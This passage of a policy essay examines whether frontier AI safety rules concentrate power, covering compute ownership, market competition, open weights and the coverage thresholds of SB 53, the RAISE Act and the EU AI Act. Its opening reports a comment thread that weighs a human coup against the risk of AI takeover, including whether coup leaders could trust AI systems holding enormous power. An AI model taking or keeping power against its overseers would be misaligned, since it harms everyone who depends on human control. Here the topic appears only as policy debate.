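Comments on Davidson's post take the argument to an awkward conclusion. One reader reasoned that if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, and if it ended the race that makes AI takeover likely, then a coup might be the best thing that could happen. By the formula, a coup that removed all risk of AI takeover would be worth it whenever that risk exceeded 10%. Someone replied that coup leaders would have to trust AI systems with enormous power when most people opposed the leaders' plans and could not be asked to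 supervise. If the systems then handed power back, alignment had probably gone well and the risk of AI takeover would have been low without the coup, so the coup would mostly have replaced futures in which nobody took over.

The same objection applies in a milder form to anyone who wants to put frontier AI under a single authority for the sake of safety. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to "avoid centralisation altogether unless it’s necessary to reduce other risks", and to protect any central project against coups. Their exception leaves room for the advocates' argument, but whoever proposes the project would have to show that a less centralized policy couldn't achieve most of the same reduction in risk. If an audit law cuts extinction risk by 1.5 points without adding any risk of lock-in, and a central project cuts it by 2 points, only the extra half point can justify the power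 the project creates. With *b* at 5, the project would fail at any *d* above 0.1.

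## Whether AI power concentrates without regulation

The comparison between extinction and tyranny has so far assumed that safety rules concentrate power. In his post, Amodei denies this and attributes the concentration to the economics of AI. In February 2026 he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident", as Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*.

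To answer the charge that safety rules concentrate power, advocates need evidence that power over AI would concentrate without the rules and that the rules wouldn't concentrate it further. They have a good deal of evidence for the first claim but much less for the second.

### Fixed costs and scarce inputs

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), the standard economic account, argues that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. Training a model costs a lot, while serving one more customer costs little. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each customer costs $50 a year to serve. To break even in a year, a company with 10 million customers has to charge each of them $150, but one with 100 million can charge $60.

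A company can also sell the same model for planning holidays and for finding errors in code, so it can spread the cost of training over many industries. Vipra and Korinek point out that having a single producer would be cheapest, because rivals duplicate one another's training, but that this producer would also have great market power.

Amodei attributes the concentration to the scaling laws, but they are not enough to explain it. They describe diminishing returns, since each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the computing power again. By itself, this favors followers, who can get most of the performance for a fraction of the money. Leaders pull away only if customers will pay much more for the best model than for the second best, or if the leaders' revenue lets them buy a larger lead.

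*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) derives a similar condition for companies in which machines do nearly all the work. Suppose a company's output is proportional to its size raised to the power γ. If γ is above 1, larger companies produce more cheaply, and a single company comes to produce nearly all output as the market grows. If γ is below 1, a company's cost per unit rises as it grows, which limits its size. Each doubling in size cuts the cost per unit by about 7% if γ is 1.1 and raises it by about 7% if γ is 0.9. Nobody knows the value of γ for AI companies, and a small difference in it could determine whether the market is competitive or a monopoly.

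Scarce inputs add to the leaders' advantage. Nvidia had an estimated 98% of the market for data-center graphics chips in early 2024, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). Skilled researchers generally prefer employers with enough chips to work on frontier models, so companies with many chips can hire them more easily.

User data seem to matter less to AI developers than to social networks. Conversations with a chatbot help its developer improve it, but Vipra and Korinek considered this effect relatively minor in 2023. Companies that run search engines, email or video services have data that newcomers can't get, and 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software by 2024. Models can generate some of the missing data, but this takes more computing power.

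Partnerships with cloud companies, which rent out computing power, also tie the leading developers to established technology firms. By late 2024, Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google's parent company had invested in Anthropic. Microsoft also hired the founders and most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Companies chose to make these deals, and competition authorities can block some of them, so governments could prevent part of the concentration that Amodei calls structural.

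AI that speeds up its maker's own research could matter more than any of this. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and its models let it work 1.5 times as fast as its rival. After a year, its lead would grow to 12 months of work at the rival's pace. Vipra and Korinek warned that if models learned to improve themselves even incrementally, early leaders that invested heavily could gain a lasting advantage. The leader could also keep its best model for its own researchers, and that advantage wouldn't show up in market shares or prices.

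### Who holds the computing power

Konwinski puts the full cost of developing a new frontier model in 2026 at billions of dollars, far above the roughly $100 million reported for training GPT-4. The published cost of a training run is usually much lower than what a newcomer would have to spend, because it leaves out the experiments that come first. Experiments used most of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

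Capital spending is also rising quickly. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion in 2025, and *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), an OECD policy brief, gives a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in August that spending across the industry would slightly exceed $1 trillion this year.

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google has about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022, most of it on chips it designed itself.

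The companies that own the chips are often not the ones using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip, and gives these central estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Computing power in use (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million |
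| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million |

The five developers therefore used about 6.1 million between them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's operating total at roughly 16 million, so the five would have used about 38% of it, and OpenAI and Anthropic together about 18%. These estimates are rough, particularly for Google and Meta, which split their chips between AI research and other businesses.

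OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's computing power is probably rising. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world total tripled. If the two companies started with 20% and both trends continued, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this calculation as a naive illustration and warns that rapid growth in capital spending may not last beyond 2026.

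In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) says about a third of the computing power coming online this year goes to the two companies, and he expects them to outbid other buyers for much of the rest. By his figures, computing power costs them $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt. Companies that earn this much from the same chips can pay more for them than other buyers, so computing power can concentrate without any safety rules.

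### What open weights change

Amodei grants that open-weight models help somewhat against concentration, but he thinks they shift power to whoever has the most chips, meaning "roughly the frontier labs plus maybe hardware providers". Whether he is right depends on whether power means having access to a model, being able to run it on a very large scale, or being able to build the next one.

Open weights do the most to secure access, because nobody can later withdraw it or change the terms. Konwinski gives the recent example of Anthropic, which adopted a policy that could silently worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system, and reversed it after researchers objected. Nobody can worsen answers this way for a researcher who runs an open model on their own machine.

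Open weights are much less useful to someone who wants to run a model on a very large scale. Anthropic's July statement describes safe open models as costing nothing "besides the compute needed to run them", but compute is most of the cost for large users. A company with 1,000 H100 chips and the weights of OpenAI's best model could run only about one copy for every 1,700 that OpenAI could run. If AI systems come to do most of the work in companies, laboratories and armies, that difference could matter more than who has the weights.

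Amodei is less accurate about who would gain from open weights. At the end of 2025 the cloud companies owned most of the chips, and the five leading developers probably used less than half of them. Open weights would therefore shift a good deal of power to the cloud companies. Customers would still be better off, because a closed model's owner decides who may offer it, whereas any cloud company can run an open one. A customer who dislikes one provider's prices or rules can move to another.

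Open models give customers less freedom when chips are scarce. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% during 2026, and attributed the rise to buying by OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two companies end up with most of the world's computing power, as Patel expects, a customer with an open model may have few places to run it.

Building the next model requires more additional resources than any other use of open weights. Other developers can retrain, study and copy from a published model, but it doesn't give them the data center, the research staff or, usually, the training data. Open weights make catching up cheaper, but overtaking the leaders still requires a great deal of computing power.

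### Competition among the leaders

The best evidence against Amodei's claim is that the market has become more competitive. In 2023, when Vipra and Korinek described a tendency toward natural monopoly, GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had released models better than the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compared this with Bertrand competition, in which companies selling near-identical products undercut one another until the price falls to cost.

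The OECD found that between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. It also found that the number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years. Few models kept such a position for more than a few months.

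The lead in capability can change even faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on an index that combines many benchmarks. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

Market shares have also evened out. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) calculates that the index for AI model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. Du calls the market "moderately concentrated" because the index is below 2,500, the old American cutoff for "highly concentrated". Antitrust agencies lowered that cutoff to 1,800 in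 2023, so the market still counts as highly concentrated under the current standard. Du's data section gives no source for the market shares, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

Cheap models account for most of the fall in prices. Du estimates that their prices halved about every 1.1 years, while prices of the most expensive models followed no clear trend. New entrants can still undercut an expensive leader. DeepSeek's first reasoning model cost $0.55 per million tokens (fragments of text), compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du takes this gap as evidence that o1's price reflected market power more than cost.

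The two sides mostly rely on different measurements:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of language models (OECD) | 9 in January 2024 | 47 in April 2026 | More competition |
| Market-share index (Du) | 4,558 in early 2023 | 2,086 in early 2026 | More competition |
| Computing power owned by five companies (Epoch AI) | 63% in early 2024 | 71% at the end of 2025 | More concentration |
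| Computing power used by OpenAI and Anthropic (Epoch AI, Patel) | About 18% of the total at the end of 2025 | About a third of new capacity in 2026 | Probably more concentration |

People who think AI markets are healthy count developers and compare prices, while those who think power is concentrating look at chips and spending. Both can be right, because many companies can sell models while a few control what everyone needs to make and run them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, stresses that the conclusion depends on how one defines the market, and that concentration doesn't by itself prove market power.

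Fierce competition may also be temporary. Korinek and Vipra suggest that companies are spending so heavily because they expect to become the incumbents in an enormous market. Elon Musk's xAI had a top-three model within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra cited as evidence that a newcomer with enough money could still break in. xAI still develops models, but by May 2026 it had agreed to rent Anthropic, one of its main rivals, the whole of one giant data center and part of another for up to $15 billion a year.

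The OECD similarly sees real competition among model developers but expects the structural risks to intensify. Computing power is probably the better guide to the future concentration that critics fear, since they worry more about who could dominate a society than about chatbot prices. But the figures on competition show that the most extreme outcome, a single company far ahead of everyone else, has not been the natural result so far.

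### Concentration with and without a rule

Even if AI tends to concentrate power, safety rules could add to the concentration. The history of the industry shows only that power can concentrate without them. OpenAI had its largest market share in 2023, before the United States or the European Union had binding safety requirements for frontier models. Its share then fell as competitors entered. Nobody can tell from this how a licensing system would have affected those competitors, because neither jurisdiction had one.

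A rule can raise or lower market concentration, depending on which companies it affects. Suppose five companies have market shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. Their Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares, is 2,250. If a rule drives out the smallest company and the others divide its customers in proportion to their size, the index rises to about 2,650. If a rule instead slows the largest company, and 10 points of its share go equally to the two smallest, the index falls to 2,050. Amodei says the rules he wants would work in the second way, while critics expect something closer to the first.

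Delay doesn't necessarily favor the leader. If every new frontier model has to wait two months for approval, they all come out two months later in the same order. But if an experienced company gets approval in two months and a newcomer needs four, the newcomer loses two months to its rival. In a market where a lead lasts only a few months, it could lose most of the benefit of having built a better model.

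Rules on open-weight models may have a larger effect. The OECD credits open-source development with lowering the cost of entry and putting pressure on incumbents' prices. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies selling access to closed models stand to benefit if open models face greater scrutiny. A rule that kept strong open models off the market would remove one of the few checks on concentration.

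Amodei's structural argument partly works against him, because the fewer competitors the economics of AI would leave, the more damage a rule does by removing one. When one of ten equal companies disappears and the others share its customers equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration rises from 1,000 to 1,111. When one of three disappears, it rises from 3,333 to 5,000. Advocates who believe that AI naturally produces only a few strong developers therefore have especially strong reason to be careful about rules that could eliminate one.

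Economies of scale also have little to do with the other half of the charge, that the proposals concentrate power in the state. A government agency that can block a model has a power that nobody had before, however many companies remain in the market, and a market-share index doesn't measure that power.

### Konwinski's permissioned frontier

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts much of the structural argument but draws a different conclusion. In his July 2026 essay, he says the concentration results from the incentives of a few organizations and individuals, not from anyone's plan. He also thinks appeals to safety are making the concentration easier to accept. He fears a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the most advanced AI only if a handful of private companies let them.

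Critics who oppose regulation in the name of open access have to explain how they would deal with private companies that already control access without the state's help. But safety advocates can't treat a concentrated market as a neutral starting point, because the companies' own safety policies help determine who gets to work on frontier AI.

Konwinski proposes a public research commons, funded by government and philanthropy, with computing power comparable to that of frontier AI labs and access to the best models. University researchers could then study advanced AI without joining a private company. He compares this to the early internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed protocols and a web that anyone could build on.

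The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests. Anyone could build on the web, but a few companies still came to dominate search and social media, and the OECD warns that AI markets could become similarly concentrated. Using a shared protocol is also cheap, whereas each group that trains a frontier model has to pay for its own computing power.

Konwinski admits the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets and hopes that scarcity would push its researchers toward ideas the companies overlook. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026. A commons that spent $1 billion a year would spend a fiftieth of that. If training costs keep falling at their recent rate, a project with a fiftieth of the money needed to reach today's frontier would reach it in roughly two to three years.

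The commons could start much closer to the frontier by building on open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by months. It would then depend on developers continuing to publish strong models. A rule against publishing them would hurt the commons far more than it would hurt OpenAI, unless the rule also guaranteed independent researchers access to closed models.

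## How many developers the rules cover

Advocates often answer the concentration charge by pointing out that frontier rules cover few developers and so place no direct burden on the rest. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as applying to "only a handful of actors", and Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it exempted startups and smaller companies. This reply is easier to check than most because the coverage thresholds are numbers in published laws.

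### The thresholds

All of the main laws and proposals start from training compute, and some add a test based on cost or revenue.

| Rule | Compute threshold (operations) | Cost or revenue test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 | Over $100 million in training compute | Vetoed |
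| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties | Took effect January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as first signed in 2025 | 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Over $100 million in compute for the model ($5 million if distilled), and over $100 million in total | Amended before taking effect |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties | Takes effect January 2027 |
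| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | None | Duties began August 2025 |

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, adopts California's two thresholds almost word for word. The act's first version used a threshold based on compute spending instead of revenue. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, that version also covered smaller models that developers distilled from a frontier model.

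The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American ones and has no revenue exemption, so the claim that rules cover only a handful of companies is weakest there. The threshold is also less rigid, since a developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk based on the model's abilities or reach.

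### What SB 53 requires of smaller developers

In his August post, Amodei wrote that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" smaller companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not exempt them completely. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

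Every frontier developer, including a startup that has never sold anything, has four main duties:

- It must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving such details as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.
- It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
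- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.
- It must not silence or punish safety staff who report a serious danger.

Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a detailed safety framework, summarize their risk assessments for the public, report to the state every three months on the risks of using their models internally, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

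So Amodei is wrong about the law, though the practical difference is small. The attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large developers, so a startup that never published its report would be breaking the law but wouldn't face a fine under the act. A safety employee could still sue the startup if it punished them for speaking up. Amodei was more careful in 2025, when he approved of the bill partly because it distinguished between large and small companies, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

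### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers seldom publish their training compute, but anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it learned from can estimate it. The usual rule is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters (weights) and *D* the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

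A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is well above the EU's line but about a third of the American one. A model trained on the same amount of text would cross the EU line at about 110 billion parameters and the American line at about 1.1 trillion.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, training it on the same text takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below every general threshold in the table.

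The formula also leaves out post-training, when developers refine a model's behavior and abilities. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count this stage, and it can decide whether a model is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite estimates that post-training took 10% to 20% of a model's total compute. At 15%, a model whose initial run took 9 × 10^25 operations would have a total of nearly 1.06 × 10^26. They also list questions that a legal definition has to settle, such as whether to count compute used to generate artificial training data, or compute wasted when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point.

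An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $140 million, not counting staff or failed experiments. Few companies without substantial revenue can pay that much, so the group with only the lighter duties under SB 53 is probably very small at present.

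### Counts and forecasts

During the debate over SB 53 in 2025, a supporter's *SB 53 FAQs* counted only two developers known to have passed both of the bill's tests, even though the revenue test was then $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are building frontier systems.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above each line. They start from Epoch AI's figures for April 2025, which showed about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26. Their calculation has three steps:

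1. They project the total computing power devoted to AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold historical growth in training compute and another researcher's forecast of 3.4-fold growth, to which they give three times the weight.
2. They assign 40% of that total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users.
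3. They divide the training share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives their median forecasts and, in brackets, the range that contains 90% of the results.

| Models | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by end of year | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, total by end of year | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
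| Above 10^27, total by end of year | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, new that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020 through 2023, the true counts all fell within its 90% ranges. They consider this strong support for the forecasts, but it's a fairly easy test because they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

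The forecasts count models, and one company can release several. If each developer with models above 10^26 had three of them, the median forecast would mean eight developers at the end of 2026 and 27 at the end of 2028. Most of the growth could instead come from the same few companies releasing more models. Kumar and Manning expect more companies to train at the largest scale, and mention xAI, Inflection and Mistral as relative newcomers. But Microsoft had already hired most of Inflection's staff, so the number of developers can also fall.

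Kumar and Manning caution that their figures aren't a direct count of the models regulated under the EU's law. Some of the models will be available only in China, and it's unclear whether the law treats image and video generators as general-purpose AI. On the other hand, the database omits less prominent models, and the forecasts leave out companies that modify somebody else's model.

Even so, "a handful" fairly describes the companies with heavy duties under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. It fits the EU's rules less well, since dozens of models are probably above the threshold already and a young company has the same basic duties as Google.

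### The cost of compliance

The lighter duties under SB 53 cost very little, since most developers would publish nearly everything in the short report anyway. The heavier duties need specialists. If a large developer employs ten people at $400,000 each to write its framework, assess risks and deal with regulators, the $4 million bill is 0.8% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million line. In August Kahn reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, of which $4 million is 0.006%. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for a violation under SB 53, in about eight minutes.

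So even above the threshold, compliance is a heavier burden for the smaller companies. The leading companies had also already done much of the work. Anthropic said in its endorsement that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The added cost for those companies is small, while a newcomer that crosses the threshold has to pay the full cost of compliance. At least for transparency rules, this weakens Amodei's claim that such proposals put frontier companies at a disadvantage.

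An extra $4 million a year is still unlikely to stop a company that can spend $140 million on one training run. Brookings mentions a worry that developers will keep their revenue or compute just below the thresholds to avoid regulation. That would make little commercial sense if the saving is this small, but more if the same thresholds triggered mandatory testing, because a delay of several months could cost a company far more than its compliance staff do.

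Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, notes that startups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds spare them higher compliance burdens. They may be right about legal advice, since a company has to find out whether a law applies to it before it can safely ignore it.

### Companies that modify or build on covered models

Many companies fine-tune existing models on their own data. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model above on a billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^21 operations, about 1/15,000 of the original training compute. SB 1047 would have made someone who fine-tuned a covered model responsible for the result only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the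 original compute. Ordinary fine-tuning uses thousands of times less compute than either threshold.

SB 53 is less clear. It counts both the original training run and later modifications toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, so if a startup lightly fine-tunes an open-weight model that already exceeds the threshold, the result may well count as a frontier model. But the act defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, which suggests that the startup isn't one. It's harder to say what happens when a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether New York's law, which has the same wording, applies to them.

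Rules on a few developers can also affect companies that have no duties under those rules. If a developer postpones a model to finish its risk assessment, every business that planned to build on the model has to wait. If the developer tightens its terms of use, its customers must comply or find another supplier. These burdens don't appear in any count of covered companies, and they would grow considerably if a regulator could block a release.

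Howard and many other critics prefer the main alternative, regulating how people use AI, but rules on use can reach far more companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users, except small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions such as those about jobs, loans and insurance. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Critics who worry about paperwork driving out small companies should be at least as wary of broad rules on use. A narrow rule on a few dangerous uses, which is closer to what Howard proposed, would avoid much of this paperwork.

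### How a fixed line fails

Training gets cheaper, so a fixed compute threshold covers more developers over time. If the computation a dollar buys keeps growing 1.3-fold a year, the $140 million training run will cost about $38 million after five years and $10 million after ten. A university or medium-sized company could then count as a "frontier" developer, although the real frontier would probably have moved far ahead. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute used for frontier models. At that rate, two years after a threshold is set at the frontier, the largest models use about 20 times that much compute.

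A company that could reach 10^26 operations for $38 million would have been exempt from SB 1047, because its model would also have had to meet the bill's $100 million cost test. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no cost test, but they impose only the lighter duties on small companies that pass the compute threshold.

A fixed compute threshold can also miss the models it was meant to cover. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. He said people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that these models fall below 10^26 even with post-training included.

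Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, pointed out that the disclosure concerns most of the models, not all, and thought the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, might well exceed 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic is a large frontier developer under SB 53. But the act's main safety duties apply only to a developer's frontier models. Anthropic could release a strong model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations without publishing a risk assessment for it, and wouldn't have to report a safety incident that involved only that model. The whistleblower protections also cover dangers from the company's smaller general-purpose models.

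California's legislators excluded models below the compute threshold as one of several changes that, according to a California Assembly analysis, narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents. New York's legislators similarly dropped the RAISE Act's provision on distilled models, which would have covered some small models with abilities close to a frontier model's.

Before McCandlish's disclosure, there were already signs that a threshold based on training compute could miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. It had learned to reason before answering, and such models improve when they get more computing power to reason with, which doesn't count as training compute.

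Both failures can happen at once. Cheaper hardware brings less advanced developers up to the threshold, while better algorithms let the most advanced ones stay below it. If algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold in a year, as the central estimate cited earlier suggests, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now. The number of developers covered then becomes a poor measure of how well the law targets the most advanced ones. A short list of covered models also gives advocates little reassurance if it omits some of the most capable.

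### Moving the line

The simplest remedy is to let somebody update the threshold, as the European Commission can in the EU. In California, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. The final act only requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027, and legislators would have to pass a new law to adopt them. This is slow when thresholds can go out of date within a year, but it prevents an official from extending the law to more companies on their own authority, which gives people who fear state control of AI a reason to prefer it.

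A threshold could also move automatically. Kumar and Manning consider one that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a stable workload for a regulator. But a model doesn't become safer because someone else trains a larger one. If the record grows 4.5-fold a year, a developer could match today's largest run in about 18 months without being covered. The rule would also need reliable figures for the largest run, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that outsiders' estimates can be quite inaccurate.

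### Revenue and capability tests

Revenue is easier to verify than compute and is clearly related to a company's ability to pay for compliance, but it is much less closely related to danger. *More on SB 53* points out that the law counts all of a company's revenue, whether or not it comes from AI. A supermarket chain that trained one model above the compute threshold would have the heavier duties, while a startup with billions of dollars from investors and no customers would have the lighter ones. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer that earned $400 million one year and $2.8 billion the next would keep the lighter duties throughout the second year. Such growth is plausible, given that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026.

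Revenue tests can also group research institutions with large companies, since a large university may take in more than $500 million a year. New York exempts academic research at its own accredited colleges and universities, but California has no comparable exemption. The public research commons that Konwinski proposes would probably train models using more than 10^26 operations, in which case it would need an exemption or its own compliance staff.

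A capability test would apply the rules to models that can do something dangerous, such as help design a pathogen. In principle this option targets risk most precisely, since it would cover an efficient but dangerous model and exempt a large but harmless one. Ball and Ramakrishnan see serious problems with it. Experts disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and the abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Companies would also have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would immediately bring new duties.

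Capability tests may also be hard on small developers because a company can calculate its compute before it starts training, but it can't know what a model will be able to do. Every developer near the limit would need to run the tests to learn whether the law applied. A low compute threshold could screen out most of them, with capability tests only for the models above it. That threshold would have to be low enough to include models like Anthropic's, so it would bring in more developers at the first stage.

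OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a measure between compute and capability. He wants companies to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Pachocki wants to limit the companies' own progress, but a law could also use pretraining loss as a coverage threshold, and it would cover an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. Both uses share a weakness. As Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later training by trial and reward that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

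### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan, a policy analyst and a legal scholar, would make the law apply to companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They present the figure only as an illustration and take no position on whether the duties should be light or heavy. They compare the approach to financial regulation, where products change quickly and a bank's duties often depend on its size.

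This would close the gap that McCandlish's disclosure revealed, since a leading company would be covered even if a particular model used little compute. It would also cover dangers not tied to any one model, such as careless protection of secret algorithms or an employee who sabotages safety systems. And the law wouldn't need to define when a modified model becomes a new one, because the company could report regularly on dangerous abilities in anything it was training or running.

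The table compares how the rules apply to four hypothetical developers. Each offers its model in California and the EU, and the leading company has trained other models above 10^26 operations.

| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company, efficient model at 8 × 10^25 | Covered | Model not covered | Heavier duties, but not for this model | Covered |
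| Startup with no revenue that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI, model at 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Lighter duties | Covered |
| Small company five years from now, model at 2 × 10^26 for $75 million | Covered | Not covered | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| Retailer with $10 billion in revenue that spends $400 million on AI, model at 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Heavier duties | Not covered |

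The spending test works best in the first three cases, and arguably in the fourth. It covers the companies most likely to be at the frontier and exempts small ones, as advocates say they want. Ball himself worries about regulating AI too early, so the proposal also shows that some people who share the critics' fears can accept a rule limited to the largest developers.

A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, as they already do in banking and labor law, and that the trick would be obvious in an industry with so few leading companies. They worry more that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss many of the developers who matter. They admit they have no very good answer. In their view, strict rules on who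 may own or use powerful models would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would instead invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

SB 53 acknowledges the same problem in its findings, which say that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". An advocate who promises that the rules will only ever cover a handful of companies therefore promises more than California's legislators did. That promise is also hard to reconcile with the argument from proliferation, that much smaller developers will be able to build models with today's frontier abilities in a few years.

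## Open-weight models below a danger threshold

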